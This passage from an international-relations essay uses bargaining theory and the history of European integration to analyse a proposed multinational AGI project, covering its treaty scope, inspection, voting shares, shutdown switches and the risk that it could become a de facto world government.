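The wording of the founding treaty may also affect whether the project expands. A treaty requiring the five governments to run one cluster and test models would be task-specific. The stated purpose of MacAskill's draft is "to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity", which almost any new task could serve. Based on the same data, a project with such an open-ended purpose would be more likely to expand.

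The testing body is the more likely of the two common bodies to gain authority. Members can see whether the cluster works and whether the others have paid, but they cannot easily tell whether another member is secretly training a dangerous model, so each has a reason to want inspectors with real powers. This is the commitment problem that Moravcsik used to explain delegation. But a member that is ahead in AI may refuse to admit such inspectors, because they would also learn its methods. Even strong inspectors would not turn the arrangement into a political union, just as Euratom's inspectors did not create one.

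### How the leader's advantage changes the bargain

The Nash formula gives each side its outside option plus half of the surplus. In this example, a joint project is worth 100, and the leader's partners count as one bloc.

| Situation | Leader's outside option | Partners' outside option | Surplus | Leader gets | Partners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming lead | 95 | 10 | None | No agreement | No agreement |
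| Large lead | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Large lead, but partners can withhold chip-making machines | 50 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Lead has shrunk | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

A leader that is overwhelmingly ahead does better alone. If its lead is large but not overwhelming, it joins the project but takes most of the benefits, which would probably include control of most decisions. MacAskill designs for roughly this situation when he gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes.

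MacAskill suggests that partners could improve their terms with threats. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips and could refuse to supply them. In the third row, this threat reduces the leader's outside option by 20, but the partners also lose their own alternative, so their share rises by only 5. Threats also have to be believed. MacAskill lists more extreme ones, including attacks on data centres, but concedes that many seem unlikely today. Countries that rely on American military protection would find even the milder threats risky.

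When the lead shrinks, the partners' share doubles. The surplus doubles too, so both sides would lose more if the project collapsed. This may make the leader more willing to accept common rules or a smaller share of the votes, as the United States did when it renegotiated Intelsat. But the partners can also more easily set up a competing project. A smaller lead would make the terms more equal but would not necessarily give the common body more to do.

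In the formula, outside options stay the same after the agreement, but a successful AI project could change them. Suppose the leader joins after its lead has shrunk, and the project then develops AGI in data centres on the leader's territory. If the leader can seize the system, its outside option might rise from 40 to 90 and the partners' might fall to zero. The surplus would then be only 10, and a new bargain would give the leader 95 and the partners 5.

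The partners therefore need a credible commitment before the project succeeds. MacAskill would give leaders of all the founding members access to switches that could shut down the data centres. He would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and, if technically feasible, divide them among the founders so that two-thirds would have to agree to their use. In the formula, these measures are meant to keep the leader's outside option low after the project succeeds. They are only as reliable as the hardware, though, and half of the data centres would be in the United States, whose government could try to disable the switches.

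### Where the European comparison breaks down

AI seems more likely than coal to produce spillover because almost every ministry could use the project's models, which could link the project to many other policies. But a technology can be useful everywhere without leading to common government. Several west European countries connected their electricity grids in the 1950s, decades before the Community had much of a common energy policy.

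AI's general usefulness strengthens the functional case for pooling, but it also gives governments a better reason to refuse, because it makes control more valuable. A government that lost a vote in the High Authority might have to close some mines, whereas one that lost a vote on access to advanced AI might fall behind in weapons, intelligence gathering and industry at once. Hoffmann expected governments to reject this kind of risk.

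The founders of the Coal and Steel Community also had a common protector in the United States, whose guarantee of western Europe's security made it easier for France to accept German industrial recovery. A project between the United States and its close partners would have the same protector, but the United States would also be the largest member and the one the others most needed to restrain. A project that joined the United States and China would have no protector. Each would suspect the other of training secret models, and neither could rely on an outside power to punish cheating. Revised neofunctionalism and bargaining theory would both predict, at most, a limited system of inspection.

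European integration was also slow. Haas looked for changes in attitude over five years, and nearly two decades passed before the Court gave Article 119 direct effect. The gigafactories are already moving slowly compared with AI development. Von der Leyen announced them in early 2025, the Commission plans to sign contracts in 2027, and the sites may take up to another 18 months to open. Some may therefore open in 2028, and by then AI companies will probably have replaced their best models several times. The smaller gigafactories need only 25,000 advanced processors in their first phase, according to Agence Europe, as many as Europe's largest AI factory already has.

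This difference in speed gives firms and officials less time to learn to rely on a common body before the problem changes. It could also bring crises sooner, which would add to the pressure for further integration that Jones and colleagues describe. But their argument depends on leaving being hard. A government can easily leave a computing cluster whose chips will be out of date in a few years, unless the project has the only models worth having.

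### A project powerful enough to govern

A project with the only models worth having might become a government without spillover. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises the argument that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if there is a large enough "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves very quickly because it does much of the research on its own successors.

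If a pooled AI project grew into a wider union, it would do so through power. If it could design better weapons, defend or disrupt any computer network, and produce most goods more cheaply than anyone else, other governments would need its permission for much of what they do, even if its treaty still described it as a research organisation. Its formal scope and level of authority would not have changed, so this would count as encapsulation under Schmitter's categories.

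Neofunctionalists and intergovernmentalists both assume that members can refuse the next step. If a pooled AI project could overpower its members, refusal would no longer protect them, so their last real bargain would be the one they made before the project became that powerful. The Forethought series therefore recommends that a coalition of democracies build AGI under explicitly temporary arrangements, with benefits and guarantees of sovereignty for countries outside it. Making the arrangements temporary may not offer much protection, since a project with this much power could refuse to renegotiate.

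The argument depends on several uncertain steps. The intelligence explosion might not happen, or might be slow enough for others to catch up. Rivals might steal the models or attack the data centres first. Even if the project gained such power, whoever controlled its computers would exercise it. That might be the host government alone, in which case one state would dominate instead of several forming a union.

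Governments' foresight would matter here as it did in Europe. MacAskill, who worries about an intelligence explosion, thinks American leaders are more likely to compare AI to electricity or the internet than to expect one. If he is right about them, they may sign what they think is an ordinary cost-sharing agreement, and it will be one unless an explosion follows. In that case, they will have agreed to something much larger than they intended. Neofunctionalists have always warned about such unintended consequences, although they expected them to come from industries and officials over many years. Leaders who expected an explosion would have stronger reasons to want a share in the project, but also to demand safeguards or build a rival.
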